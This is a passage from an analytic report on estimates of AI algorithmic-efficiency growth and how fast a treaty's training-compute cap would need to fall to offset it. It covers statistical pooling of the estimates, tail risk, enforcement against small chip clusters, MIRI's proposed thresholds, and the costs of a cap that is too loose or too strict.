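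Any fall between 4× and 63× lies inside both intervals, so even a clean result could reveal a very slow or very fast year but hardly distinguish 10× from 20×. If efficiency improved at the old rate of 3× a year, for example, the winning model would need 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is outside Shah's interval and inside Scher's. The two central forecasts are close, which is more informative. Shah also said that 3× was too low for this kind of progress, so by the end the two differed by a factor of less than two. He added that the forecast would overstate what he would call catch-up progress, because it measures progress by benchmark scores.

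### Ho's best guess, and the rest of 2026

Ho's estimate of 10× a year is higher than most of the statistical estimates because none of them fully captures post-training. He has estimated elsewhere that the first reasoning models were worth about a tenfold gain in compute on some benchmarks. But he also doubts his own number. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar. He thinks better data explains much of the gap, but admits that the numbers may not add up. Eli Lifland made a similar judgement in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* in 2025 and settled on 6.3× a year.

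Papers from the second half of 2026 mostly reused these estimates and added few new measurements. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, gave a range of 3× to 60× a year. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pooled four older estimates, including the 8.4-month figure for language models (2.7× a year), the nine-month figure for image classification (2.5×), and 3.2× from the falling price of running open models, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×.

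The price figure comes from work that Hans Gundlach and colleagues first reported in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5× to 10× a year, and attributed about 3× a year to algorithms after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. The 3× figure agrees well with the training estimates, but it concerns the price of using a model. That price can fall even when training compute doesn't, because a developer can use more training compute to get a model that is cheaper to run.

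Some people expected AI systems that write code to speed up algorithm research in 2026. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for a speedup in public records, including those for nanoGPT and CIFAR-10, two contests to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contestants have used language models to set some of the records, but METR found no clear change in the pace, which it called surprising. Leading companies don't publish their own gains, so the finding covers only open, small-scale work up to that point.

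### Catch-up and frontier progress

The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues tried to measure progress at the frontier, while Scher tried to measure the catch-up rate. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, and Scher included them because developers will in practice learn from whatever models exist.

Distillation can let a developer catch up with very little compute. In an example Ho gives, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of its larger teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. A developer who is catching up also knows that the target is attainable, and often roughly how others reached it. But extra compute may bring smaller returns at the frontier, in which case a good algorithm is worth more compute there than further back. The measured gap is smaller than it appears from the headline numbers. Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper estimates 5× a year with distilled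 models included, slightly less than without them. Its own version of Scher's method gives a median of 10×, with a range from 2× to 400×.

The rate a cap must offset depends on where the cap stands relative to models that already exist. In the 2025 dataset, at least three models used more than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 300 times the 10²⁴ at which the draft treaty's ban begins. Developers under such a cap would spend their first years matching what others had already built, so the catch-up rate would apply to them. If the cap stayed at 10²⁴, they would close the 300-fold gap in about 2.1 years (ln 300/ln 16) at Scher's median rate of 16× a year, or in 3.2 years at a frontier rate of 6× a year. A planner who used the frontier rate could therefore overestimate the period of safety by about a year.

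The frontier rate applies once permitted models match the strongest model that anyone can learn from. If the dangerous level of capability is above that of every existing model, the cap must offset fast catch-up progress first and slower frontier progress later. If it is at or below the level of existing models, the cap only has to offset catch-up progress.

Two things could slow catch-up under a cap. First, governments could restrict access to the stronger models, which would leave less to copy. Developers already do this to one another. Scher cites reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models. But governments cannot recall open models that people have already downloaded. Second, a cap that forbade new large models would eventually end one source of progress in small ones. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that small models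 keep getting better largely because developers distil them from ever-better large ones. The catch-up rate measured in 2023–2025, when the largest models were improving quickly, may therefore be too fast for a cap's later years. It is still the safest guide to the first years, when developers could gain much by distilling existing models.

### Gains that grow with scale

All four estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size of run, which may not be true. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP but multiplies it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues tested for this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where the transformer's advantage over an older network, the LSTM, rose from 6.3× to 26× as compute grew thirtyfold. Each tenfold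 increase in compute therefore multiplied the advantage by about 2.6. In a revised version of the paper, the advantage still rises, from 7.9× to 29×.

Gundlach and colleagues also tested other improvements, such as new optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters) and ways of encoding word order, by removing them one at a time. Most were worth less than 2×, and their value did not depend on scale. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, were worth 7.9× at small scale, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×. Extrapolating to the size of 2023 models, they estimate a total gain of 3,360× from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that comes from two changes whose value grows with compute, the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain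 might be only 20×.

Part of the measured progress could therefore come from larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who keeps one modern design and only increases compute along the historical trend. Measured against the LSTM, that developer's efficiency appears to grow 63% a year. If the eight-month trend, about 2.8× a year, included all of that growth, the rate for developers who could not scale up would be about 1.7× a year (2.8 ÷ 1.63).

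When setting a cap, it makes sense to measure algorithmic progress from the best method available on the day the cap takes effect. The starting level already accounts for the transformer's past gains, and the cap prevents developers from gaining more from it through larger runs. Only future discoveries weaken the cap's effect, and if the most valuable ones again favour large runs, they will help developers less as the cap falls.

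A low cap may also make algorithmic improvements harder to find. Methods that work well at scale can look unimpressive in small tests, so Gundlach and colleagues warn that regulatory limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, efficiency growth is proportional to growth in the compute used for experiments, so a cap could slow progress if it slowed that growth. A cap on each training run does not limit a company's total compute for experiments, but companies that cannot train larger models may buy fewer chips.

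*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a simple model with extreme scale dependence. Better algorithms raise capability proportionally as long as training compute, T, exceeds the quality of the algorithms, A. Once A reaches T, better algorithms stop helping, and capability stays at T² until compute grows. If the world worked like this, even a fixed cap would eventually hold capability constant. The main reason for doubt, which the paper also gives, is that researchers facing a long limit on compute would have a strong incentive to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress favoured large runs partly because developers could afford them.

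The transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the results depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data or post-training. Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Scale dependence is a good reason to expect gains from new architectures to slow under a cap, but it gives little reason to expect the same of gains from data and post-training, which would continue to loosen the cap even if architectural gains slowed.

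### Byrnes's sceptical reading

Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, goes further. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. He thinks the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact, arguing that the method would show progress every year even if developers had adopted the transformer in 2018, changed nothing afterwards and trained larger models. One commenter doubted this because the study includes models of many sizes from the same years, so its equation should in principle be able to separate the effect of date from the effect of compute. Byrnes replied that Epoch's result was easy to misread, but that he was not accusing Epoch of a mistake.

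Byrnes checks his view against nanochat, a recent small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600× less. Over seven years, that is again a halving time of about nine months. Byrnes suggests that the saving might divide into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from running the chips more efficiently and 8× from better data.

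In Byrnes's split, only the algorithms and the data would loosen a cap that counts operations. Together they would loosen it by 5 × 8 = 40× in seven years, or 1.7× a year. Byrnes offers the split as a plausible story and did not check it closely, and GPT-2 is far less capable than the models that worry regulators.

Several commenters thought Byrnes had undercounted. One listed more than a dozen techniques used in recent Chinese models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, and estimated that a single new optimiser gave a gain of about 2×. Gundlach replied that his team had deliberately stopped at 2023. Byrnes then raised his figure for learning algorithms from 3×–5× to 10×. He also accepts that better data and training for reasoning have made models much more capable, but he counts these gains separately from his 30%. A regulator could not leave them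 out, because a model that becomes dangerous through better data is as dangerous as any other.

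## From estimates to a range of outcomes for the cap

The estimates differ too much for a planner to pick one and treat it as known. A schedule that suits algorithmic progress of 3× a year fails badly at 60×. The planner needs to know how likely each rate is and how it would change the effective compute the cap permits, and so has to convert the published intervals into probabilities.

### Fitting a distribution to an interval

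The simplest method assumes that the pace of progress, measured in orders of magnitude a year, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The mean is the midpoint of the interval. The standard deviation is half the interval's width divided by 1.28 for an 80% interval, 1.64 for 90% or 1.96 for 95%.

In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho guessed 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The base-10 logarithms of 2 and 50 are 0.30 and 1.70, so the midpoint is 1.0, which matches his central figure, and the half-width is 0.70. Dividing the half-width by 1.28, the value for an 80% interval of a normal distribution, gives a standard deviation of 0.545. The 95th percentile is then 1 + 1.645 × 0.545 = 1.90 orders of magnitude, or 79× a year, and the 99th is 186×. Mistaking Ho's range for a 95% interval would give a standard deviation of 0.36 and a 99th percentile of only 68×.

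The method works less well for the 2024 language-model study by Ho and colleagues because its intervals are lopsided. The first version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 0.43 orders of magnitude a year, with a range of 0.25 to 0.80. The midpoint of the range is 0.53, or 3.4× a year, compared with the reported 2.7×. The mismatch is much worse with the published version's pooled interval, which is 1.7 to 22.5 months around an estimate of 7.5 months. After the same conversion, the midpoint is 14× a year, compared with the reported 3×.

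A bell curve fits these intervals better on the logarithm of the halving time. The fast side is still a little longer than the slow side, so it is safer to measure the spread from the median to the fast end, which matters most for the risk that the cap falls too slowly. For the first version, the standard deviation is ln(8.4/4.5)/1.96 = 0.32. The 99th percentile is a halving time of 8.4 × e^(−2.33 × 0.32) ≈ 4 months, or an efficiency gain of 8× a year.

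| Estimate | Bell curve on | Median (a year) | 90th percentile | 95th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2026 guess | Orders of magnitude a year | 10× | 50× | 79× | 186× |
| Scher's own view | Orders of magnitude a year | 20× | 200× | 380× | 1,300× |
| 2024 study, first version | Log of halving time | 2.7× | 4.4× | 5.3× | 8.0× |
| 2024 study, published and pooled | Log of halving time | 3.0× | 19× | 47× | 640× |

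The last row treats the published interval as a 95% interval. If it is a 90% interval, the 95th percentile would be 133× instead of 47×. The two versions of the study have nearly the same median but very different upper percentiles. A planner who wants to guard against fast progress should use the pooled interval, since the narrow one assumes that a single equation is correct.

### Combining studies that share data

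Averaging several studies usually gives a more precise answer than any one of them because independent errors partly cancel, but the studies of algorithmic progress are not independent. The 2025 benchmark study by Ho and colleagues and the time-horizon study by Whitfill and colleagues both used Llama 3.1 models to estimate what extra compute is worth. If those models are unusual, as Ho's team suspected, both results are off. Epoch AI supplied much of the data, and Anson Ho worked on two of the studies. The benchmark study also gives 6×, 9×, 10× or 20× a year from one dataset, depending on the method and on which models count as the frontier, so these estimates should not be counted as four studies.

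Suppose a planner pools four measured rates: 3×, 3.5×, 6× and Scher's median of 16×. On a logarithmic scale, they average 0.75 orders of magnitude, or 5.6×, a year, with a standard deviation of s = 0.33. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.33/√4 = 0.16 and an 80% interval of 3.5× to 9.1×.

Now let every pair of studies have errors with correlation ρ. An error that all the studies share moves the average but doesn't show up as disagreement between them, so the spread between studies understates how wrong they might be. For n studies, the standard deviation of the average becomes

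s × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / (n(1 − ρ))].

No one has measured ρ for these studies. In their 2024 dataset, Ho and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.45 between the errors of models from the same paper. With that value, the standard deviation of the average doubles to 0.34, and the 80% interval widens to between 2.1× and 15×. The four studies then provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The exact figures depend on a correlation taken from a different set of estimates and on only four data points, but the finding that the interval widens is reliable.

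In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli pools four estimates differently. He gives a sixth of the weight to each of three training estimates and half to an estimate based on the falling price of running models, because he is interested in the cost of running AI researchers. He averages the rates to get the centre and the sources' standard deviations to get the spread, which gives 2.5× a year with a 95% range of 1.5× to 7.5×.

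Averaging the standard deviations keeps the range from shrinking as sources are added, which would happen if we wrongly treated them as independent. But it ignores how much the sources disagree. One of Tadepalli's four estimates, for the part of algorithmic progress that does not depend on scale, is 1.09× a year, far outside the range of the pool that includes it.

The missing disagreement can be added back, because the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a mixture of estimates is the average variance within them plus the variance between their centres. In the 2025 benchmark study, the three Llama families imply 5×, 4× and 20× a year, each with its own interval. Their standard deviations average 0.22 orders of magnitude. Including the disagreement between the families gives a standard deviation of 0.38, with the disagreement accounting for two-thirds of the variance.

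Such a pool should exclude personal estimates. Ho and Scher formed theirs after reading the published studies, so including them would count the same evidence twice. Ho's guess is still a reasonable starting point on its own because it covers post-training and has a wide range, and the calculations below use it.

### Three years under an eight-month schedule

A cap that halves every eight months falls by a factor of 22.6 in three years, from 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²² FLOP. The drift depends on the true halving time.

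| True halving time (months) | Efficiency rate (a year) | Drift after one year | Drift after three years | Largest permitted effective compute after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.8× | 0.64× | 0.26× | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| 8 | 2.8× | 1× | 1× | 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 5.3× | 1.9× | 6.5× | 6.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.6 | 10× | 3.5× | 44× | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 64× | 23× | about 11,600× | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |

Halving times of 14 and 5 months are near the ends of the interval in the first version of the 2024 study, and 2 months is close to Scher's weighted mean. With a 2-month halving time, the largest permitted effective compute would be about 40 times the compute of the largest models in the 2025 dataset.

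Under Ho's guess, there is about an 84% chance that the eight-month schedule is too slow, a 70% chance that permitted effective compute grows more than 6.5-fold in three years, and a 7% chance that it grows more than 11,600-fold. Under the narrow interval from 2024, there is about a 5% chance of growth above 6.5-fold and almost none above 11,600-fold.

### Why not average the halving times?

Suppose a planner thinks halving times of 14, 5 and 2 months are equally likely. Their average is 7 months, which suggests lowering the cap by a factor of 3.3 each year. But the three rates of progress average 0.93 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 8.5. If progress ran at that rate, a cap based on the 7-month average would let effective compute grow 17-fold in three years.

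The average halving time is misleading because slow cases dominate it. If the planner changed the slowest possibility from 14 months to 28, the average would rise to 11.7 months and the cap would fall by only 2× a year. But 14 and 28 months are both slow, at 1.8× and 1.3× a year, and the dangerous two-month case would be as likely as before. The average of the rates would fall only from 8.5× to 7.7×.

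Ho and colleagues report an extreme case in a footnote to the 2024 study, where they tried estimating progress without transformers, which removed about half their data. The central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A halving time of 34.8 months means slow progress, and a negative one means that methods are getting worse. Both ends describe slow change, at 1.3× and 0.76× a year. Averaging the two halving times gives 2.1 months, which would mean progress of about 52× a year, while averaging the two rates gives almost no progress.

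### Holding expected effective compute constant

Averaging the rates correctly is still not enough to keep the expected value of permitted effective compute (its probability-weighted average over all possible rates) constant. Effective compute grows exponentially with the rate, so an unexpectedly fast rate adds far more than an equally surprising slow one takes away.

Let r be the efficiency rate in orders of magnitude a year, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let d be the decline rate on the same scale. The drift after T years is then

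10^((r − d)T).

If r follows a bell curve and stays constant over the period, the average of 10^(rT) is

10^(μT + (ln 10)σ²T²/2).

The last term is the extra growth that comes from uncertainty. For the expected drift to be 1 at the end of T years, 10^(dT) must equal this average. Taking logarithms and dividing by T gives

d = μ + (ln 10) × σ² × T/2.

With Ho's guess, μ is 1 and σ² is 0.297. Over one year, d = 1 + 2.303 × 0.297/2 = 1.34, so the cap has to fall about 22× a year, more than twice the central estimate of 10×. Over three years, d is 2.03, or 107× a year. With the narrow 2024 interval (a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.14 on this scale), the three-year figure is 3.9× a year, compared with a central rate of 3.4×. The correction grows with the square of the standard deviation, so it matters far more for an uncertain planner than for a confident one.

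A single decline rate cannot hold expected effective compute constant throughout the period. If the cap falls 107× a year, the expected value drops to 0.17 of its starting level after 18 months, then returns to 1 at the end of the third year. To keep it constant, the cap would have to fall faster over time, starting at a rate of 10× a year and passing 48× a year by the end of the first year.

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that fell 107-fold each year would be about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP after three years. One A100 chip performs that many operations in about 45 minutes. No one proposes a cap this low, and it is worth understanding why the formula produces one before using the formula.

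### What the tail does to the answer

The three-year result comes almost entirely from rates of progress that Ho probably never had in mind. Half of the expected effective compute comes from cases where methods improve more than 1,100× a year, which have a probability of about 1 in 12,000 under the fitted bell curve. Ho's stated 80% interval doesn't determine the probability of events that rare, so that figure comes from the shape of the curve.

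If the planner keeps the curve but rules out rates above 200× a year, the top of Scher's range, the decline rate needed over three years drops from 107× to 47×. The rate needed over one year drops only from 22× to 19×, because half of the one-year expectation comes from rates above 48×, which Ho thought about 10% likely. The one-year figure therefore depends much more on Ho's stated estimates than the three-year figure does.

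A bell curve may also make fast rates too unlikely. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a common choice when extreme values are more frequent than a bell curve implies. When it has the same median and 80% interval as Ho's guess, its 95th percentile is 101× a year, compared with 79× for the bell curve, and its 99th is about 870×, compared with 186×. The statistical estimates that divide by a small, uncertain number are especially likely to have a long tail of fast rates.

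With these longer tails, expected effective compute is infinite, and no decline rate can hold it constant. The same is true of the curves fitted to the 2024 halving times and of Tadepalli's pooled distribution. Real progress has limits, so the infinite expectation is a fault in the curves. The formula is therefore only as reliable as the planner's judgement about the fastest plausible rate, and that judgement matters more the longer the schedule runs.

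The bell curve is also wrong at the slow end, though this error does less harm. It gives about a 3% chance that methods get worse over time, which is probably too high because developers can keep using the old ones. Percentiles up to at least the 95th are less sensitive than the expected value to assumptions about the far tail.

### An unknown constant rate or a changing one

The formula assumes that the rate is unknown but the same every year, so any error repeats each year and the standard deviation of the total gain is σT. If the rate instead varied independently each year around a known average, fast and slow years would partly cancel, and the standard deviation would be σ√T. The decline rate that holds expected effective compute constant would then be μ + (ln 10)σ²/2 for a period of any length.

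The truth is probably a mixture. Let σ_c² be the variance of the constant part and σ_v² the variance of the part that changes each year. The two formulas combine into

d = μ + (ln 10)/2 × (σ_c²T + σ_v²).

The table applies this to three years of Ho's guess. The middle row assigns a third of the variance to yearly changes.

| Assumption | Standard deviation of the three-year gain (orders of magnitude) | 80% interval for the three-year gain | Decline rate that holds expected effective compute constant |
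|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown but constant | 1.64 | 8× to 125,000× | 107× a year |
| One-third yearly variation | 1.44 | 14× to 71,000× | 63× a year |
| Independent each year | 0.94 | 62× to 16,000× | 22× a year |

Rare breakthroughs give a rough idea of how much yearly variation to expect. If a gain as large as the transformer's 9.6× has a one-in-nine chance of arriving in any year, breakthroughs alone give each year's progress a standard deviation of about 0.3 orders of magnitude. The corresponding variance is roughly a third of the variance in Ho's guess, so the middle row uses that share.

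Most of the uncertainty, however, is about the past average rate. A benchmark that exaggerates progress, or a wrong figure for the value of extra compute, distorts every year's estimate in the same direction, so these errors don't cancel out over time. A planner should therefore stay closer to the top row than the bottom one.

Changes in the rate may also last. Ho and colleagues estimated that growth in frontier capabilities sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their scale. That is a factor of 1.95, just below the doubling they had set as their threshold. The evidence is weak because their method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average on simulated data with no acceleration, and because the capability trend includes the effect of extra compute. But if the speed-up was real, it continued after 2024 and did not average out.

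Such shifts could persist because, in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the efficiency rate adjusts within months to any lasting change in the growth of experimental compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also suggests that progress has looked steady partly because compute has grown regularly. A cap could disrupt that regular growth, and the historical data don't show how the efficiency rate would respond.

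For a one-year schedule, all three assumptions give the same decline rate of 22×. The choice between them matters only if the schedule runs longer without correction.

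## What each kind of error costs

The argument for a safety margin is that a loose cap can do permanent harm, while officials can correct a strict one. This is mostly right, but if a strict cap drives governments out of the agreement, that is also hard to undo.

### How a slow decline could end in disaster

If the cap halves every eight months and algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, the effective compute allowed under the cap grows 44-fold in three years. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of how task length scales with compute, the best legal model could then complete software tasks about 5.6 times as long as the best one could at the start (44^0.454).

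Whether that does harm depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs, which nobody knows. Suppose the dangerous level lies between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ FLOP with the methods available when the cap begins, and each order of magnitude is equally likely. A 44-fold drift covers 1.6 of the four orders of magnitude, so there is a 41% chance that the cap now permits a dangerous model. If methods improve only 5.3× a year, the drift is 6.5-fold and the chance is 20%. The range is invented, but for any wide range the risk grows with the logarithm of the drift.

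Drift could also speed itself up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments must act before anyone trains a model that can automate much of AI research. Such a model could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for limits on hardware. The true halving time would then shorten when the cap was already too loose.

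Regulators would probably find out late, because a developer can only test a model's abilities after training it, and the tests may miss abilities that users later draw out. By then the model is a file of parameters that people can copy. A ban on further training would not stop people from running the copies, which takes far less hardware than training. Governments would also have to control how people run models, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures. By their count, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have published the parameters of many of these. Because nobody can recall published models, the agreement they propose lets people keep using them and limits only their further training.

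### MIRI's case for braking early

*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, explains the thresholds in that proposal. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs above 10²³ FLOP that further train an existing model. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP beforehand, and inspectors would approve and monitor them. Smaller runs would need no permission. The body in charge could exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

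The ban's threshold is well below the compute used to train the leading models. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute. MIRI does not think the leading models of the time posed the danger it is concerned about, which comes from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every cognitive task. Its stated aim is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial rise in catastrophic risk, and it accepts that a threshold set too low would sacrifice a great deal of value.

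MIRI chose a low threshold because no method can locate the dangerous level. Scaling laws predict how well a larger model will predict text, but not what it will be able to do, and they hold only while algorithms and data stay the same. Meanwhile, AI companies had begun saying that they could not rule out their models helping novices to make biological or chemical weapons. MIRI compares setting the threshold to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the correct decision is to "slam on the brakes".

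The comparison is a good argument for starting the cap low, but it doesn't help much in deciding how fast the cap should fall afterwards. It also makes braking look almost harmless. A driver who stops loses a few minutes, whereas governments that stop give up real benefits and may lose their treaty partners.

MIRI's agreement sets no schedule for lowering its compute thresholds. Officials may change them as needed, but the agreement relies mainly on a ban on research into better training methods to stop efficiency from improving. Monitored runs could use only approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method would alert inspectors to illegal research. Scher and colleagues reason that a limit on compute alone would let capability grow through algorithms. If efficiency tripled each year, the clusters inspectors must watch would shrink by two-thirds annually, until ordinary consumer computers became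 dangerous. A single invention could also bring years of average progress at once, with little warning.

MIRI calls its thresholds a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins, and that 10²² FLOP is too little even with whatever researchers discover illegally afterwards. It expects one or two years to pass before an agreement takes effect. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then be as effective as a run 3 to 9 times as large is today. At 10× a year, it would be as effective as a run 10 to 100 times as large.

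After that, the outcome depends on how much research the ban prevents. Suppose that methods would otherwise improve 10× a year and the ban stops 80% of that progress, measured in orders of magnitude. The remaining 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would add up to a factor of 100 in ten years. A run just under 10²² FLOP, which needs no permission, would then match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the first day. MIRI's team wants the halt to last for decades if necessary, so a fixed cap needs either an almost complete research ban or occasional cuts.

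Nobody has enforced a ban like this on a field with so much private research. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But research is much easier to hide than a building full of chips, and they admit that restricting it is normally a bad idea. A planner who expects the ban to work only partly can also lower the cap on a schedule, just fast enough to offset the progress the ban doesn't prevent.

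### What an over-strict cap gives up

If the cap falls 10× a year while methods improve only 3×, permitted effective compute shrinks by a factor of 3.3 a year, or 37 over three years. By the same conversion as before, the best new model would then handle tasks about a fifth as long as the best new model could at the start. If the agreement lets people keep using models that predate it, most of today's uses could continue. People would lose whatever better models would have made possible, such as faster medical research.

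A falling cap would restrict specialised models early. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, mentions xTrimoPGLM, a model of protein sequences. Its training used about 6 × 10²³ operations, six times the threshold at which the 2023 US executive order on AI began to require reports on biological models, but it did not appear riskier than earlier ones. Under a cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP, training it would become illegal after about six months if the cap fell 3× a year, or three months if it fell 10× a year. Exemptions could allow models like this, but officials would have to judge each case.

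A strict cap may also gain time when it is least useful. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses limits on the share of computing power that companies may spend on research. It argues that a constant slowdown gains most of its extra time while models are still weak, when the time is worth least, because more capable models could help with safety research. The same would apply to a cap that lowered permitted capability from the first year. Scher and colleagues doubt that more capable models would help enough, because those models might themselves be unsafe. If they are right, time gained early is worth about as much as time gained later, and this drawback of a strict cap mostly disappears.

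### Smaller clusters and ordinary computers

A cap that falls by a factor of *a* each year takes ln 100 / ln *a* years to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP. 10²² FLOP is a natural floor because MIRI set it high enough that hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross it by accident.

The cap becomes hard to enforce well before it reaches the floor. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 NVIDIA H100 data-centre chips outside monitored facilities. They calculate that 16 of these chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. At that speed, a developer would need about 130 chips to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days.

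| Cap falls by (a year) | Years until it reaches 10²² FLOP | H100s needed to reach the cap in 90 days, after one year | After two years | Months until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 43 | 14 | 23 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 13 | 1.3 | 11 |
| 22× | 1.5 | 5.9 | 0.27 | 8 |
| 50× | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.05 | 6 |

The 22× row shows the rate of decline that held expected effective compute constant for one year under Ho's guess. If the cap falls at that rate, an unmonitored cluster could break the law with a three-month run after eight months. If it falls 50× a year, a single chip could do so in under five days by the end of the second year.

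Inspectors would struggle to find such clusters. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The 130 chips that matter on the first day are already close to that hardest group.

A lower cap also brings more people under the law. If a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs a million dollars, one of 10²² costs about $10,000, which a university group or a determined amateur could afford. Heim and Koessler warn that as training gets cheaper, even a fixed threshold catches developers with fewer resources, for whom the rules are more burdensome. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and warns that the growth could strain governments' ability to monitor them.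 That forecast is for a fixed threshold ten times higher than the starting cap here.

A cap that keeps falling would eventually cover ordinary computers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes limiting compute controls to specialised AI chips, which would spare consumers. This exemption works only while consumer hardware is too slow to train a model at the cap. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

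Only part of this burden comes from lowering the cap too fast. If methods improve 10× a year, small clusters can train what once took large ones, and a slower cap would make those runs legal. Some of the burden is unnecessary when the cap falls faster than methods improve. If methods improve 3× a year and the cap falls 10× a year, regulators reach the 10²² floor more than two years before they need to.

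### What happens if governments leave

A strict cap gives governments reasons to withdraw. Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their agreement the loss of beneficial AI, harm to industry and financial markets, possible leaks of secrets through inspection, and the end of America's technological lead. A cap that falls faster worsens at least the first two. It also makes cheating more rewarding, since a country that ignores the cap gains a bigger advantage when everyone else is training smaller models.

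Their agreement requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. But they acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite sanctions and went on to test nuclear weapons. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations. These cases show that states do leave arms agreements, but not how much a stricter compute cap would raise the odds of a state leaving.

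A state that left the agreement and kept its chips could train a large model quickly. Scher and colleagues assume a speed at which 100,000 H100s would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. They recognise this weakness in letting chips remain in use, and hope that monitoring and the threat of enforcement will make up for it.

The models that follow could be much stronger than any before them, because developers would combine large runs with methods that had improved in the meantime. After three years of progress at 3× a year, a run as large as the largest earlier ones would have 27 times their effective compute, or 1,000 times at 10× a year. Without a cap, developers would have passed through the levels in between, and society would have had some time to adapt to each.

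If old models stay in use, the size of this jump from the strongest existing model to the strongest new one depends on how much methods improved and how many chips countries built. The speed of the cap's decline and its final level hardly matter. A strict cap makes the jump more likely because it makes withdrawal more likely, but it could also make the jump smaller if researchers limited to small runs found fewer improvements.

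### Is only one of the errors irreversible?

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave the standard argument for caution when one choice is permanent. They considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain and development can't be undone. If better information will arrive, preserving the area has an added value because it leaves both options open. They called this quasi-option value. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Both papers showed that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

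For example, suppose a loose cap brings 1 unit a year more in benefits than a strict one for two years. It also has a 10% chance of permitting a dangerous model that does permanent damage worth 15 units. A planner who must choose one cap for both years, and who compares expected values, picks the loose cap because it is better by 2 − 0.1 × 15 = 0.5 units.

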